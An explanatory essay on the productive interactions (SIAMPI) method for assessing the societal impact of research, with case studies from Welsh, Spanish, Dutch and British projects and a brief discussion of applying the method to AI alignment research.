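# The productive interactions approach to the societal impact of research, and its use for AI alignment research

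## What the productive interactions approach is

The productive interactions approach is a method of evaluating research and its effects. An assessor traces the contacts between researchers and their stakeholders, meaning the people and organisations outside the research group who use the work, pay for it or feel its effects, including researchers in other fields. The assessor then looks for changes in what those stakeholders do. Such a change is a societal impact if research contributed to it. A European team developed the approach between 2009 and 2011 in a project called SIAMPI (Social Impact Assessment Methods through the study of Productive Interactions). The team used the term "social impact" for societal impact.

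### Time lag and attribution

The method responds to two problems: impact often comes years after the research, and it has several causes. Spaapen and van Drooge argued in *Introducing ‘productive interactions’ in social impact assessment* (2011) that this makes it hard to tie a particular effect to particular research.

The time lag matters because research assessments cover short periods. In the Netherlands they generally cover the previous six years, according to *Evaluating the societal relevance of academic research* (2010), a guide from the Dutch project Evaluating Research in Context (ERiC). A mathematical result may have no use when it appears but help with a logistics problem years later, long after the assessment is over. Barker, Cox and colleagues (2011) gave a medical example in *Final report on social impacts of research*, the closing report of SIAMPI. Researchers who want to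 reduce deaths from a certain cancer may work on a diagnostic that finds it early. The diagnostic could be ready in a few years, but any fall in deaths would show much later.

Attribution means crediting an effect to one piece of research as its cause. Barker and colleagues thought this was rarely possible. In their example, an improvement in people's quality of life may depend on social and cultural studies, environmental research, work on food safety and health care research combined, and new regulations or decisions inside firms may also help. They settled for contribution, which means showing that research was one of several causes. Attribution requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the research, whereas contribution requires a credible path from the research to the people who changed what they did.

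Researchers and stakeholders interact early on the path from research to impact. In *Understanding societal impact through productive interactions*, a study of computer science first published as a journal article in 2014, De Jong, Barker and colleagues (2015) argued that assessors should record present interactions rather than speculate about future effects, because these interactions make later impact more likely. They based this on four projects, examined mainly in retrospect. Such cases can show that contact came before impact, but not how often the same sort of contact produces no impact. Molas-Gallart and Tang (2011), in *Tracing ‘productive interactions’ to identify social impacts*, made a parallel argument about attribution. They held that following interactions is an effective way to study the impact of social science research, which is usually one part of a larger political process.

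### What makes an interaction productive

Spaapen and van Drooge defined productive interactions as exchanges between researchers and stakeholders that yield knowledge that the participants value and that is "both scientifically robust and socially relevant". They call an interaction productive when it leads stakeholders to try to use research results, practical information or experiences. Research Impact Canada's *Productive Interactions*, a review for university staff who connect researchers with users of research, quotes Spaapen and van Drooge on both points.

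For Barker and colleagues, an interaction is productive if it leads a person or organisation to act differently, whether that is the researchers or the people they interact with. If dementia researchers change their questions after talking with a patients' charity, the conversation was productive, but it has no societal impact until someone outside the research group, such as the charity or a clinic, also does something differently.

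Under this test, nobody can tell on the day of a meeting whether it was productive, because that depends on whether someone later changes their behaviour. The approach therefore saves time over waiting for the final effect only if the first change in behaviour comes well before it, as it probably often does. For example, a health authority may start drafting a guideline long before any patient is better off, and the drafting already counts as a change in behaviour.

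The definitions are also circular. If a stakeholder's change of behaviour both makes an interaction productive and counts as the impact, then "productive interactions lead to impact" is true by definition for the stakeholder's side of the exchange. It is still an open question which kinds of contact, and with whom, tend to precede such a change.

Later users of the method distinguished interaction from impact in different ways. De Jong and colleagues counted changes in stakeholders' attitudes and opinions as impact, along with changes in behaviour, but treated knowledge transfer as interaction. Burghardt (2022), in *Productive interactions/SIAMPI*, a guide for Erasmus University Rotterdam, objected that the method has no clear boundary between an interaction and its impact, and in a case study for the same university accepted that interactions could to some extent count as impact themselves.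 Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same workshop was an interaction or an impact.

### The three tracks

Barker and colleagues sorted interactions into three types. A direct interaction is personal contact, face to face or by phone, email or video. For example, a professor who sits on a ministry's advisory committee interacts directly with its officials.

An indirect interaction passes through a carrier, such as a report, an exhibition, a film or a piece of software. ERiC's guide gives the example of a database on juvenile crime. Researchers can use it to analyse what leads young people into crime, and policy makers can use it to design prevention, possibly without meeting the people who compiled it. The category is so broad that it includes learning about a study from a newspaper.

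Financial interactions are economic exchanges, such as a research contract or a contribution in kind like the use of a laboratory. Barker and colleagues also included intellectual property agreements and correspondence about contracts. They thought this type differed from the other two because money is not mainly a way to pass on knowledge and usually follows earlier contact. A company that commissions a second study from the same group has shown that it found the first contact worth paying for, which is useful evidence even when nobody can say what the company did with the results.

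A single relationship can involve all three types of interaction. Barker and colleagues described an academic who is paid to consult for a government office, writes reports that officials read, and meets with her clients. The fee is a financial interaction, the reports are indirect interactions and the meetings are direct ones. An assessor who counts each type separately will find three interactions where the officials would probably see one working relationship. If the office then changes a policy, it may be impossible to tell whether the report or the conversation about it led to the change.

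Barker and colleagues concluded that in such tangled cases the distinction between interaction and impact may become fuzzy. ERiC's list of things for assessors to consider has the same difficulty. It includes contract research as a sign of stakeholders' interest and follow-up projects by stakeholders as a sign that the research made a contribution, so a follow-up project under contract would fit both entries.

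### The three steps

The procedure has three steps. An assessor identifies the main channels of interaction on each track, interviews researchers and stakeholders to identify the main societal impacts, and then looks for evidence that connects the channels with the impacts.

The approach relies mainly on interviews, because interactions often leave no documents. For their computer science cases, de Jong and colleagues wrote separate interview guides for researchers and stakeholders. They asked researchers who used their work, how contact with those users came about and what resulted from it. They asked stakeholders how they used academic knowledge, what effect it had on their organisation and what contacts they had with stakeholders of their own. The last question helps an assessor trace a result one step further, to people the researchers may never have met.

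Finding the connecting evidence is the hardest step and the one with the least guidance. Barker and colleagues used interviews and documents, and said they started from instances of impact and traced these back to the researchers. Research Impact Canada interpreted the two 2011 journal articles as tracking forward from a collaboration to whatever came of it. The steps allow either direction. An assessor who starts from impacts may never learn of the contacts that came to nothing. Working forward reveals those contacts too, but someone then has to ask partners from years ago what happened, and Research Impact Canada judges that most universities lack the resources for this.

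None of the steps estimates what would have happened without the research. A completed assessment can establish that a ministry read a report, met its author and then changed a rule, but finding out whether the ministry would have changed the rule anyway requires a separate inquiry.

Practitioners have complained that the method leaves too much open. Research Impact Canada's reviewer called it yet another framework, and said it organises stories about impact more clearly but provides no measures to go with them. Burghardt noted that it doesn't specify a period for an assessment or account for interactions that were blocked or that could have happened but didn't. These omissions matter most for learning, because a group that wants to improve its contacts needs to know where they failed.

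### From Dutch assessments to a European project

The approach grew out of dissatisfaction with how committees assessed university research, which was mainly by its publications in prominent journals. Between 1998 and 2002, a Dutch network of researchers and policy makers called sci_Quest studied about thirty research programmes to give the committees information about each programme's dealings with industry, government and the public. Twelve of the programmes were in agricultural science at Wageningen, and the rest were in pharmacy at Utrecht and Groningen. *Evaluating Research in Context* (Spaapen, Dijstelbloem and Wamelink, 2007) describes the resulting method. An assessor established the research group's mission, drew up a quantitative profile of its output and contacts, consulted its stakeholders, and brought the findings back to the group for a debate about strategy. SIAMPI kept the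 stakeholder consultation, but its three steps include nothing equivalent to the quantitative profile.

In 2006 the main Dutch science policy organisations started ERiC. By 2010 the partners were the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, the research council NWO, the associations of the universities and of the universities of applied sciences, and the Rathenau Institute, which studies the science system. They ran pilot studies in architecture, law, and electrical and mechanical engineering, and wrote their guide to supplement the national protocols for research assessment.

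The organisations behind ERiC also coordinated SIAMPI. Jack Spaapen of the Royal Academy led the project, which ran for two years from March 2009. The project sheet *SIAMPI*, a copy of the EU's record, lists a total cost of €989,744, of which the EU's Seventh Framework Programme paid €793,302. The Academy received a little over three fifths of the EU's money, and the rest went to the Spanish National Research Council, the University of Manchester and the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme in Paris. A fifth partner, the University of Twente, received none.

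The team chose four fields in which it expected different degrees of societal impact: nanotechnology, health, information and communication technology, and the social sciences and humanities. The health cases were all Dutch, while the cases in each of the other fields came from more than one country. The case studies are best read as exploratory, as Barker and colleagues called them, because the team was still working out the method as it applied it.

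### Categories that kept changing

SIAMPI's applicants started with four tracks, which they called "people, texts, artefacts and support". CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists them as direct personal contacts, outputs such as expert reports and clinical guidelines, the transfer of goods such as products and therapies, and funding or other support. ERiC's guide of June 2010 used nearly the same four. By SIAMPI's final report, texts and artefacts had merged into the indirect track.

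De Jong and colleagues reduced the types of interaction to two, direct and indirect. They treated funding as a resource that an interaction may involve, like the use of research equipment or agreements on intellectual property. However, they still wrote of "financial interactions" when they compared their cases. A grant can therefore be an interaction in one assessment and a feature of an interaction in another, so anyone who compares counts between studies has to check the categories first.

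The applicants used "people" in the early scheme to mean personal contact, from simple meetings to elaborate research collaborations, and did not mention people who change jobs. ERiC's partners thought such moves worth recording. Their sample indicators include graduate mobility for architecture, and staff exchanges and the number of PhDs in industry for electrical engineering. But SIAMPI had no separate track for job moves, which fit its existing tracks badly. A researcher who leaves a university for a firm takes her knowledge along without a report or a contract, and her conversations with her new colleagues happen inside the firm, so they are not contact between researchers and stakeholders.

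### Contact as the premise, learning as the purpose

Spaapen and van Drooge summarize the premise of the approach as "in order to have impact, you have to have contact". The project's applicants had promised the EU to show that interactions are a necessary condition for societal impact. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as contact. If reading a newspaper article is enough, almost every use of research involves contact, and hardly any case could refute the premise. The claim is bold if contact requires a two-way exchange, and the project's own cases did not fully support that version.

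Spaapen and van Drooge wanted research evaluation to put learning before judgement. To judge, an assessor has to compare groups and say which did better, perhaps with money at stake, whereas an assessor who works for learning helps a group and its partners see which of their contacts lead to something. The interviews suit learning well. In one SIAMPI case, a stakeholder had clearly changed its behaviour because of research but did not know it until the interview. That discovery is useful for learning, but a committee that had to pass judgement might worry that the interviewer had helped to produce the testimony.

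Burghardt's case study shows what learning can look like. In 2021 a team at Erasmus University interviewed eight people involved in a project that taught teachers to use nudges (small changes in a setting that steer behaviour). The team then drew a map of the stakeholders and how involved each one was, and the partners discussed the map at one of their own meetings while the project was still running.

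The preference for learning was never absolute. ERiC's guide also served accountability, and Barker and colleagues recommended that the EU use productive interactions as a proxy for the dissemination of results when it judged which research proposals to fund.

### Alignment research as a hard case

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It was not among SIAMPI's cases, so applying the approach to it goes beyond the evidence behind the method. De Jong and colleagues placed artificial intelligence among the fields that combine standardised research methods with a wide variety of audiences, but alignment research has a much narrower audience. Its main users are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which also employ many of the researchers. Much of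 the contact between researchers and users consists of unpublished conversations and advice, or of people changing jobs. An outside assessor can therefore list only some of the channels, and interviews with stakeholders depend on whether a handful of companies will let their staff talk.

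## Social science and humanities research in Wales and Spain

Barker and colleagues compared a research centre in Wales with 15 research groups in Spain for SIAMPI's study of the social sciences and humanities. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) funded the Welsh centre, the Centre for Business Relationships, Accountability, Sustainability and Society (BRASS) in Cardiff. The Spanish groups belonged to CSIC, the national research council, which carries out research itself.

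### Design and interviews

The ESRC pays for projects and centres that start and end on known dates, so an assessor can ask what came of a particular investment. Most of CSIC's money is core government funding, and its groups work for many years with no end date. Much of their work in these fields was never part of a formal project. British research policy had also long emphasised impact, whereas Spain had no formal approach to assessing it.

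The team chose the 15 CSIC groups because its earlier research had found them active outside academia, and because together they covered a wide variety of fields. That is a sensible way to find different kinds of interaction, but it can't show how common those kinds are at CSIC.

Molas-Gallart and Tang studied six areas of work at BRASS. They used two open-ended questionnaires, one for researchers and one for stakeholders. Each covered the context of the research and the setting in which people might apply it, then the productive interactions, and finally the outcomes and impacts associated with them. Research Impact Canada complained that the article does not include the text of the questionnaires. Molas-Gallart and Tang called their own analysis "one more in a long line of 'story-telling' assessments".

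They nevertheless claimed that tracking interactions deals with the attribution problem. Three examples in SIAMPI's final report support that claim to very different degrees.

### Grass fires in South Wales

A consultancy that had worked with BRASS researchers introduced them to the fire service in South Wales. The researchers contributed social marketing techniques, which adapt commercial marketing to change behaviour for a social purpose. Barker and colleagues reported that grass fires then decreased, and attributed the decrease to these techniques. This was one of the rare cases where they thought attribution was possible.

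They did not name the campaign, but it was almost certainly Project Bernie, which Cardiff academics developed with the South Wales Fire and Rescue Service, partly with ESRC money. *Unintended consequences in demarketing anti-social behaviour* (Peattie, Peattie and Newcombe, 2016) described how it worked. From 2003 to 2009 the service faced an average of 3,592 deliberate grass fires a year, which cost about £7 million annually. Better equipment and fire safety lessons in schools had made no measurable difference.

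The partners spent twelve months finding out why people in the town of Tonypandy set fires. Their interviews and focus groups suggested that the practice was a local tradition going back three generations, and that young people saw it as joining in with the community. Boredom also played a part. At Easter 2010 the service therefore offered teenagers 16 days of activities with some risk, such as abseiling. Fire crews patrolled the hillsides, shops were asked to stop selling lighters to youngsters, and closer work with the police led to the first arrests for setting grass fires. Local pupils designed the campaign's mascot, a sheep called Bernie.

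The fire service logs every fire it attends, so the academics could measure the outcome without relying on anyone's opinion. The counts were still hard to interpret because they vary so much with the weather. In the six weeks around Easter, Tonypandy had 206 deliberate grass fires in 2007 and 44 in 2008, with no campaign in either year. The academics therefore compared Tonypandy with Aberdare, a similar town nearby where the campaign did not run.

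During those six weeks in 2010, Tonypandy had 64 fires and Aberdare had 124, a ratio of 0.52. Over the previous six years the totals were 523 and 552, a ratio of 0.95. The first ratio is about 0.54 times the second, so Tonypandy had roughly 46% fewer fires than expected from its past ratio to Aberdare (95% confidence interval 25% to 61%). Over the next six months, fires in the Tonypandy area remained 37% lower than expected.

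Tonypandy had only six fewer fires in 2010 than in the same weeks of 2009, when it had 70. On those figures alone, the campaign would have looked like a near failure. The comparison with Aberdare showed that 2010 was a bad year for fires and that Tonypandy did unusually well in it.

However, there was only one comparison town. Most of the gap opened in the fortnight after Easter, when Aberdare had 84 fires and Tonypandy 25, so an unusual outbreak in Aberdare could have exaggerated the effect. Such an outbreak probably doesn't explain the entire effect, since fires across the local authority area rose from 429 in 2009 to 633 in 2010.

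The claim about attribution therefore holds for the grass fires, but only because someone had measured the outcome separately. The fire log and the comparison with Aberdare provided the counterfactual for the campaign, and tracing contacts linked the campaign to the academics, who had helped design and run it. Even together, the two kinds of evidence can't separate what the patrols and arrests would have achieved without the marketing from the effect of the whole campaign.

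Perceptions alone could have misled an assessor. In the follow-up survey, about 15% of local children thought that fires had increased, perhaps because the campaign had made them notice fires they used to take for granted. But the project's interviews and observation revealed changes that a log of fires could not record. Crews stopped driving to grass fires with lights and sirens on, which had made starting one more exciting, and stopped letting local youths help put fires out, as they sometimes had. These changes in a stakeholder's behaviour count as societal impact whether or not the number of fires fell.

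The fire service took over running the campaign within a few years, and the academics stayed involved only in assessing it. The later results are weaker evidence. In 2011 the service recorded 27% fewer fires than in 2010 over the six-week campaign period, despite the hottest and driest April on record, but Peattie and colleagues had no control area that year. Bernie was still visiting primary schools in 2016, when deliberate grass fires fell by 45% on the year before, according to News.Wales' *South Wales Sees Deliberately Set Grass Fires Cut By Almost Half* (2016). But fires in Tonypandy had fallen by more than that between 2007 and 2008 without a campaign.

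### Talks about mining in Argentina

Another BRASS project concerned mining in Argentina, where communities had opposing interests and views. The researchers first reached the people involved through a network of common friends and relatives. They then created the conditions for talks between the communities, which Barker and colleagues called unprecedented.

The team treated the talks as an outcome of the researchers' interactions, but said it was too early to know their final impact, such as a change in how companies mined. SIAMPI's own definition is less strict. If communities that had never negotiated sat down together because of the researchers, they had already changed their behaviour, and that is a societal impact whether or not the talks did anyone any good.

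Tracing contacts works fairly well for the first step. The participants could say who had approached them and why they had agreed to come, and the lack of earlier talks makes it less likely that these talks would have happened anyway. Tracing contacts is much less useful for explaining any later change in mining. A company might change its practices because of the talks, a new regulation or a fall in metal prices, and interviews with people who attended would not be enough to determine which. An assessor would need records of mining practice from before and after the talks, and preferably also from a similar district without talks.

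### Spanish music of the sixteenth century

In the Spanish example, researchers at CSIC find Spanish music of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries in archives and libraries, transcribe it and explain its historical context. Much of this music survives only there, in notation that most modern musicians can't play from.

In *Innovation systems in motion*, Castro-Martínez, Recasens and Jiménez-Sáez followed one such group's work with Lauda Música, a small record company in Madrid. In 2004 the regional government commissioned the company to produce a disc of music for *Don Quixote*, to mark the 400th anniversary of the novel's first part. The researchers' informal help was decisive in finishing the disc on time and to the required scholarly standard. In 2005 CSIC and the company signed an agreement to publish a collection. Six more discs followed, and the four most recent contained previously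 unrecorded works.

Both sides changed how they worked. The researchers began to choose composers and texts that suited the next recording, and to transcribe scores with the performers' needs in mind. The artistic director used their documents to decide how to direct and perform the pieces. Recasens worked for Lauda Música, so this account comes partly from a participant, who knew the collaboration well but was a less independent judge of its success.

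The researchers' contribution is easy to see because the discs contain their transcriptions. It is less clear what would have happened without CSIC. The company's managing director was a musicologist who specialised in the Spanish Baroque, so he might have recovered some of this music anyway, though more slowly.

The value of the discs is even harder to judge. The audience for this music is small and often expert, so sales or concert attendance would make the impact look slight. Barker and colleagues suggested judging the work by how it helps, alongside other contributions, to rescue past culture and make it understandable in its original context. That standard is fairer to a cultural good, but it gives an assessor no obvious way to conclude that a project has failed, because almost any recovered score adds something to what people know of the period. Counting the works performed for the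 first time would be more definite, but it would measure the amount of music recovered rather than how much it matters to anyone.

### How contacts began and lasted

The record company's formal agreement was not typical of CSIC. Many of the Spanish researchers interviewed had known the same stakeholders for more than 20 years, far longer than most contracts last, and often worked with them one to one. They frequently collaborated without a contract, mainly because no money changed hands. These relationships would score nothing on the financial track, and neither would unpaid advice to an AI company.

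Members of the same team later used two studies of CSIC researchers to examine how much of the researchers' collaboration was informal (Olmos-Peñuela, Molas-Gallart and Castro-Martínez, 2014, *Informal collaborations between social sciences and humanities researchers and non-academic partners*). They objected that studies of how research contributes to society usually concentrate on contracts, patent licences and new companies. A university that counts only these may conclude that its researchers, especially those in the humanities, have few outside partners when they have many.

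At BRASS, many of the contacts had begun while the centre was running, and brokers, people who know both sides and introduce them, mattered more. The consultancy was the broker for the fire service, and friends and relatives were the brokers in Argentina. In most of the British cases, the broker was another professional. An assessor who interviews only the researcher and the final user may miss the broker who brought them together.

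In both countries, publications often came before personal contact. Several stakeholders had learnt of a researcher or group by reading their work, and then got in touch. A count of meetings would miss this role of publications. For example, a charity might read an article, call its author and change a policy after several conversations. Its staff may credit the conversations, but they would not have known whom to call without the article. Interviews can recover this sequence if people remember it, but they are much less likely to reach readers who used an article and never contacted its author.

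### What managers had not known

The interviews revealed interactions and contributions to society that research managers had not known about, and so could not mention when accounting for their institutions' work. This is probably the study's most practical result, and it does not depend on attribution. A manager who learns that a researcher has advised the same museum for 20 years can support that relationship, or at least avoid disrupting it, without proving what the museum would have done without the advice.

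Barker and colleagues also said that researchers and stakeholders came to understand better how people could apply the research, and that the approach had been very well received, though the second claim is the team's own account of responses to its work. Research Impact Canada described a related benefit at the BRASS centre, which found that assessing interactions encourages collaboration because it directs attention to stakeholders as well as to the final impact.

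Spain has since produced far more data on such activities. In *The forms of societal interaction in the social sciences, humanities and arts*, Giménez-Toledo, Olmos-Peñuela and Castro-Martínez studied how researchers in different fields pass on knowledge, using more than 16,000 applications and 81,000 contributions, with supporting documents. This much data allows comparisons that 15 groups cannot support. But requiring documents for each contribution probably favours activities that leave written records, and many of the long friendships at CSIC left none.

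### A difference without an explanation

Barker and colleagues admitted that their approach had revealed the contrast between brokers in Britain and long relationships in Spain but could not explain it by itself. They also could not predict whether old relationships or new links would dominate in a given research setting.

The study's design makes the contrast between the two countries hard to explain. The British side was one temporary centre that studied business and sustainability, while the Spanish side consisted of permanent groups, and the direct long-term links were typical of their humanities research. The contrast could be due to national habits, the subject or the form of funding.

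The age of the relationships may matter as well. The team found that brokers were active in the early stages, before people knew each other. A Spanish researcher who had worked with the same theatre director for 20 years might also have met him through a friend, but neither might think to mention it in an interview. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare new and old relationships within the same field in both countries.

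## Computer science research in the Netherlands and Britain

Of the four fields that SIAMPI studied, information and communication technology is the closest to AI research. De Jong and colleagues described four projects from this field in their 2014 article, three from a Dutch computer science department and one from a British research programme. De Jong reprinted the article as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Engaging scientists* (2015). One of the projects produced a striking result that hardly anyone used, so the projects test the method in a way that the Welsh and Spanish cases did not.

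### Standards set by peers

The team treated computer science as a "professional adhocracy", which in Richard Whitley's classification of scientific fields is one whose researchers use standardised methods and serve a wide variety of audiences. Engineering, biomedical science and artificial intelligence are also in this class. The social sciences are "fragmented adhocracies" because they have varied audiences but less standardised methods. Chemistry has standardised methods but few kinds of audience. Alignment research also has a narrow audience, so in this respect it may be closer to chemistry than to the rest of AI.

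In a professional adhocracy, peers set the standards for good work even though much of the audience is outside the field. A computer scientist may write software for hospitals and police forces, but her next job depends mostly on what other computer scientists think of her papers. Stakeholders therefore have limited influence. Barker and colleagues found that the Dutch department's stakeholders could get researchers to modify their research questions but did not frame the projects, and that researchers would walk away from conditions they could not accept. For example, one company had forbidden a research team to involve people from certain national backgrounds over security concerns.

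The classification of computer science is uncertain. *Understanding societal impact through studying productive interactions* (de Jong, Barker and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the study, linked computing in its abstract to the fragmented adhocracies, the class to which the 2014 article assigns the social sciences. The 2014 article uses the difference between the two classes to explain why, in the interviews, social scientists found the method helpful for legitimising their work with outsiders, whereas computer scientists seemed to care less about the esteem that such work brings. This contrast may well be real, but the explanation depends on a classification that changed within a year.

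### Choosing the projects

The team picked two settings that differed in how early outsiders became involved. In Britain, it chose a research hub that the universities of Newcastle and Dundee ran under the UK's Digital Economy programme, with companies, charities, local government and some 3,000 volunteers. In the Netherlands, it chose a department with an excellent scientific reputation and no predetermined audience outside research. Barker and colleagues identified it as the Free University in Amsterdam's informatics department, which had about 230 people.

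De Jong and colleagues reported 30 interviews of one to two hours each, with four researchers and five stakeholders for the Dutch department and 18 researchers and three stakeholders for the British programme. But in SIAMPI's final report, Barker and colleagues gave a total of 37 for the whole field, 20 with researchers and 17 with stakeholders, and only three researchers and four stakeholders in Amsterdam. Their total includes a third case, on EU programmes, which probably accounts for some of the extra stakeholders but can't explain why they counted fewer researchers than De Jong and colleagues did.

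A second interviewer checked the transcripts and coding, and interviewees corrected factual mistakes in the descriptions of their projects. According to the team, researchers and stakeholders gave consistent accounts. This agreement makes the sequence of events fairly reliable, but it is weaker support for claims about causes, since both sides of a successful collaboration may overestimate its effects.

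The team selected four of the many examples in the interviews to show a diversity of interactions and impacts, partly because it could reconstruct them in enough detail. Selecting for detail probably favours projects whose participants stayed in touch, because contacts that faded out are harder to reconstruct. Those contacts are also more likely to have led to nothing.

### From a web language to forensic software

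In the 1990s a Dutch professor of knowledge representation took part in a ten-year effort to develop a standard language for ontologies on the web. Knowledge representation is the study of how to write down knowledge so that computers can reason with it. An ontology is a formal description of concepts and the relations between them, which lets software process the content of information as well as display it. The research produced new web standards and one of the most cited papers in the field. It also led to a spin-off company founded by a former classmate and friend of the professor.

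Between 1998 and 2001 the professor took part-time leave from his university to work with the company, where his main task was to demonstrate what the technology could do. An agreement gave the company all the intellectual property. The company hired engineers from a polytechnic where its founder had worked, and the professor wrote scientific papers with its staff.

From 2001 to 2005 the company tried to turn the technology into a practical tool. The owner paid for the development, and the company ran pilot projects in sectors including the building industry and education. It also joined EU-funded projects with universities and large telecom and insurance firms. The professor now met the company every three months, alerted it to new standards and formats, and introduced it to people he knew. His research group supplied interns and skilled employees, who gave him another link to the company.

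Product development took from 2006 to 2008. The company reduced the tool to its core and gave presentations to police departments. It now needed knowledge of marketing and software engineering more than new research, so its meetings with the professor fell to two a year. In 2009 it launched a product for investigating large numbers of emails and data files. The professor joined its scientific board, and a joint venture with a software vendor set up a worldwide sales organisation within nine months. Police departments in the Netherlands, China and the United States, as well as international accountancy firms, bought the software and used it to investigate crime and fraud.

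A police department that investigates files with a new tool has changed what it does, so this is clearly a societal impact. De Jong and colleagues also described economic and safety impacts. The sales support the claim of an economic impact. But De Jong and colleagues gave no figures on cases solved or fraud detected, so the gain in safety is a reasonable expectation that they did not test.

The path from research to product is easy to follow because the same professor was involved throughout. But his role shrank from a part-time post to quarterly meetings, then to half-yearly meetings and a seat on a board. An assessor counting meetings in 2008 would have seen a declining relationship, a year before the product became a success.

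The company's employees are harder to classify. Over the years it hired many of the group's former master's and doctoral students. The team's overview of the four projects appears to list interns and graduates as indirect interactions, along with scientific papers, but hiring employees with additional skills as a direct one. Presumably the team thought that graduates carry knowledge from the professor to the company, as a report would. But a graduate can also answer questions and adapt a method to a new problem, every day for years. An assessor who counts graduates as indirect interactions may therefore overlook the company's closest contact with the research.

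### A breast cancer protocol in logic

A Dutch researcher in knowledge representation and his colleagues were the first to show that tools based on mathematical logic could represent medical knowledge. The European Commission funded the work with a blue-sky research grant. Experts in both fields had expected it to fail. Medical researchers thought their knowledge was too complicated to capture in logic, and logicians thought it was not precise enough.

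The test case was a protocol for treating breast cancer. Once someone has written a protocol's recommendations as logical statements, a computer can help check whether they conflict. For example, one recommendation might call for a treatment that another excludes for the same patient. After a few years, an international consortium applied the approach successfully and found that existing recommendations were inconsistent. The researchers worked closely with an institute responsible for improving the quality of health care, including its protocols, but not with medical researchers.

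Medical practice hardly changed. The researcher explained that the financial cost outweighed the improvement in quality, that few people had the skills to apply the method, and that it would require substantial changes in medical routines and culture. De Jong and colleagues called this a lack of absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to take in and use outside knowledge.

The researcher did not try to create that capacity. He told the interviewers that he was "neither paid nor rewarded for knowledge transfer" and had not become a scientist to do such things. He reused the work in a new project that aimed to combine protocols with data from patients' health records. That project could still lead to a use in medicine, though less directly.

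The study did affect one stakeholder, the quality institute, which realised that it should improve its internal procedures. De Jong and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and opinions as impact, so this should count. Yet they classed the project as an outcome with potential impact, and in their comparison they called it a case without impact. If only changes in behaviour count, whether the project had impact depends on whether the institute revised its procedures, which they did not report.

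### Brain images and field hockey

In 2003 the Dutch government funded nearly 40 research programmes at a total cost of €802 million and made their leaders responsible for passing on what they learnt. One programme developed computing facilities and methods for other sciences. It built on the work of a computer science group that had created a general platform for distributed computing, which divides a large task among many machines.

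A senior researcher in medical informatics at a university medical centre started to adapt the platform for use there and needed a test case. He approached a radiologist who was studying brain images to find biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease, measurable signs that drug companies used in clinical trials. The radiologist had thousands of images, and his software took half a year to analyse them. Even so, he could not see the value of the platform and was reluctant to use it.

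By coincidence, the radiologist played field hockey with a man who worked for a computing support organisation and had helped the informatics researcher. The man persuaded the radiologist to try the tool. The radiologist then discussed his needs with the informatics researcher many times. The informatics researcher also acted as a translator between him and the computer scientists, who preferred to give their support by email. The participants sent more than 700 emails. The resulting tool was 300 times faster than the old software, so an analysis that had taken half a year could run overnight.

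For an interview study, this is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the conversation at hockey. The radiologist had already heard about the tool and was unconvinced, so he would probably have kept his old software for longer. There is also little doubt about what caused the gain in speed, because it comes from the software itself.

The benefit to patients is much less certain. The tool came into wide use within the medical centre, and de Jong and colleagues wrote that people expected it to speed up the search for a cure for Alzheimer's. They gave no evidence for this, and slow image analysis is only one of many obstacles to a cure. They called the result a societal benefit, provided that medical researchers count as stakeholders of computer scientists, but an assessor who required a change outside research would have to wait for one.

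Peer standards affected this project too. Computer scientists regard frontier research in medical imaging as applied work, so those on the project expected that a joint paper would be hard to publish in their core journals and did not put effort into one. A search for joint publications would therefore have missed the collaboration.

De Jong and colleagues seem to have counted both the emails and the software as indirect interaction, although SIAMPI's final report defines email as direct contact. An assessor could therefore see this collaboration as mostly personal or mostly indirect, depending on which SIAMPI publication they follow.

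### The Ambient Kitchen

The British project involved users in the research from the beginning. Researchers at Newcastle built a laboratory kitchen with sensors in the floor, cupboards, kettles and food containers. The sensors and electronic tags showed where people were and how they used food and utensils. According to *Ambient Kitchen*, a page by Newcastle's Open Lab research group, adapted utensils also contained wireless accelerometers, which measure movement. The team wanted to find out how such technology could help people live at home, particularly older people and those with dementia.

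The researchers recruited volunteers through local government departments and charities such as the Alzheimer's Society. The volunteers helped to formulate the research strategy, took part in design and assessed the results. Some researchers joined the charities themselves, which kept them in touch with potential users. They also demonstrated the kitchen to students, city councillors, companies, journalists and members of the public. According to Barker and colleagues, both of the hub's universities employed staff specifically to recruit users and help them take part in the research, and Dundee had designed its computing building to make interaction easier.

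The project was still running when the team wrote it up, and its full impact was not yet known. De Jong and colleagues nevertheless classed the result as a use of knowledge. They listed the kitchen and its prototype system as the impact, but these are products of the research. To show societal impact, they would have needed evidence such as a charity changing its advice or a household cooking differently. The volunteers' influence on the researchers does not count as societal impact.

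Open Lab also describes a portable version, AK-Lite, which consists of utensils with accelerometers, extra sensors for ovens, taps and food containers, and a tablet computer. The group intended it for experiments in real homes, and it costs considerably less than the full kitchen. Its lower price and portability remove one obstacle to use, but they are not evidence that anyone outside the research adopted it.

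### Support after the research

De Jong and colleagues compared the forensic software with the cancer protocol and concluded that interactions after the research ends seem to be important. Both technologies were promising, and the protocol project's stakeholders acknowledged its value. But the professor kept helping the company for a decade, while the protocol researcher stopped promoting his method. They attributed the difference mainly to personal networks. A friend of the professor owned the company and many of the professor's former students worked there, while the protocol researcher had no comparable ties.

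The two groups of users also differed. The company could sell its software to one police department at a time. The health service would have needed further innovations and changes in many organisations to use logic in medical protocols, in a profession with strong institutions, strict regulation and established interests. Neither the researcher nor the quality institute had good connections to the main players. The radiologist's situation was far simpler because a group of medical researchers can adopt a tool without waiting for the rest of the profession.

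The team summarised the four projects by the type of research, the complexity of the stakeholder community and whether there was a strategy for impact:

| Project | Research | Complexity | Strategy for impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic software | Basic | Low | Yes | Societal benefit |
| Cancer protocol | Basic | High | No | Outcome with potential impact |
| Brain images | Basic | Low | Yes | Societal benefit |
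| Ambient Kitchen | Applied | High | Yes | Use of knowledge |

The cancer protocol differs from the other two basic projects in both complexity and strategy, so comparing the three can't show which of these factors mattered. The Ambient Kitchen could have helped settle this, because it combined a complex community with a strategy, but its impact was not yet known.

The protocol researcher knew from the start that his project would not lead to a marketable tool, whereas the professor had a company that wanted his help. Continued support may therefore be partly a result of somebody already expecting to use the research, and not only a cause of its use. If so, making researchers stay in touch after a project would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

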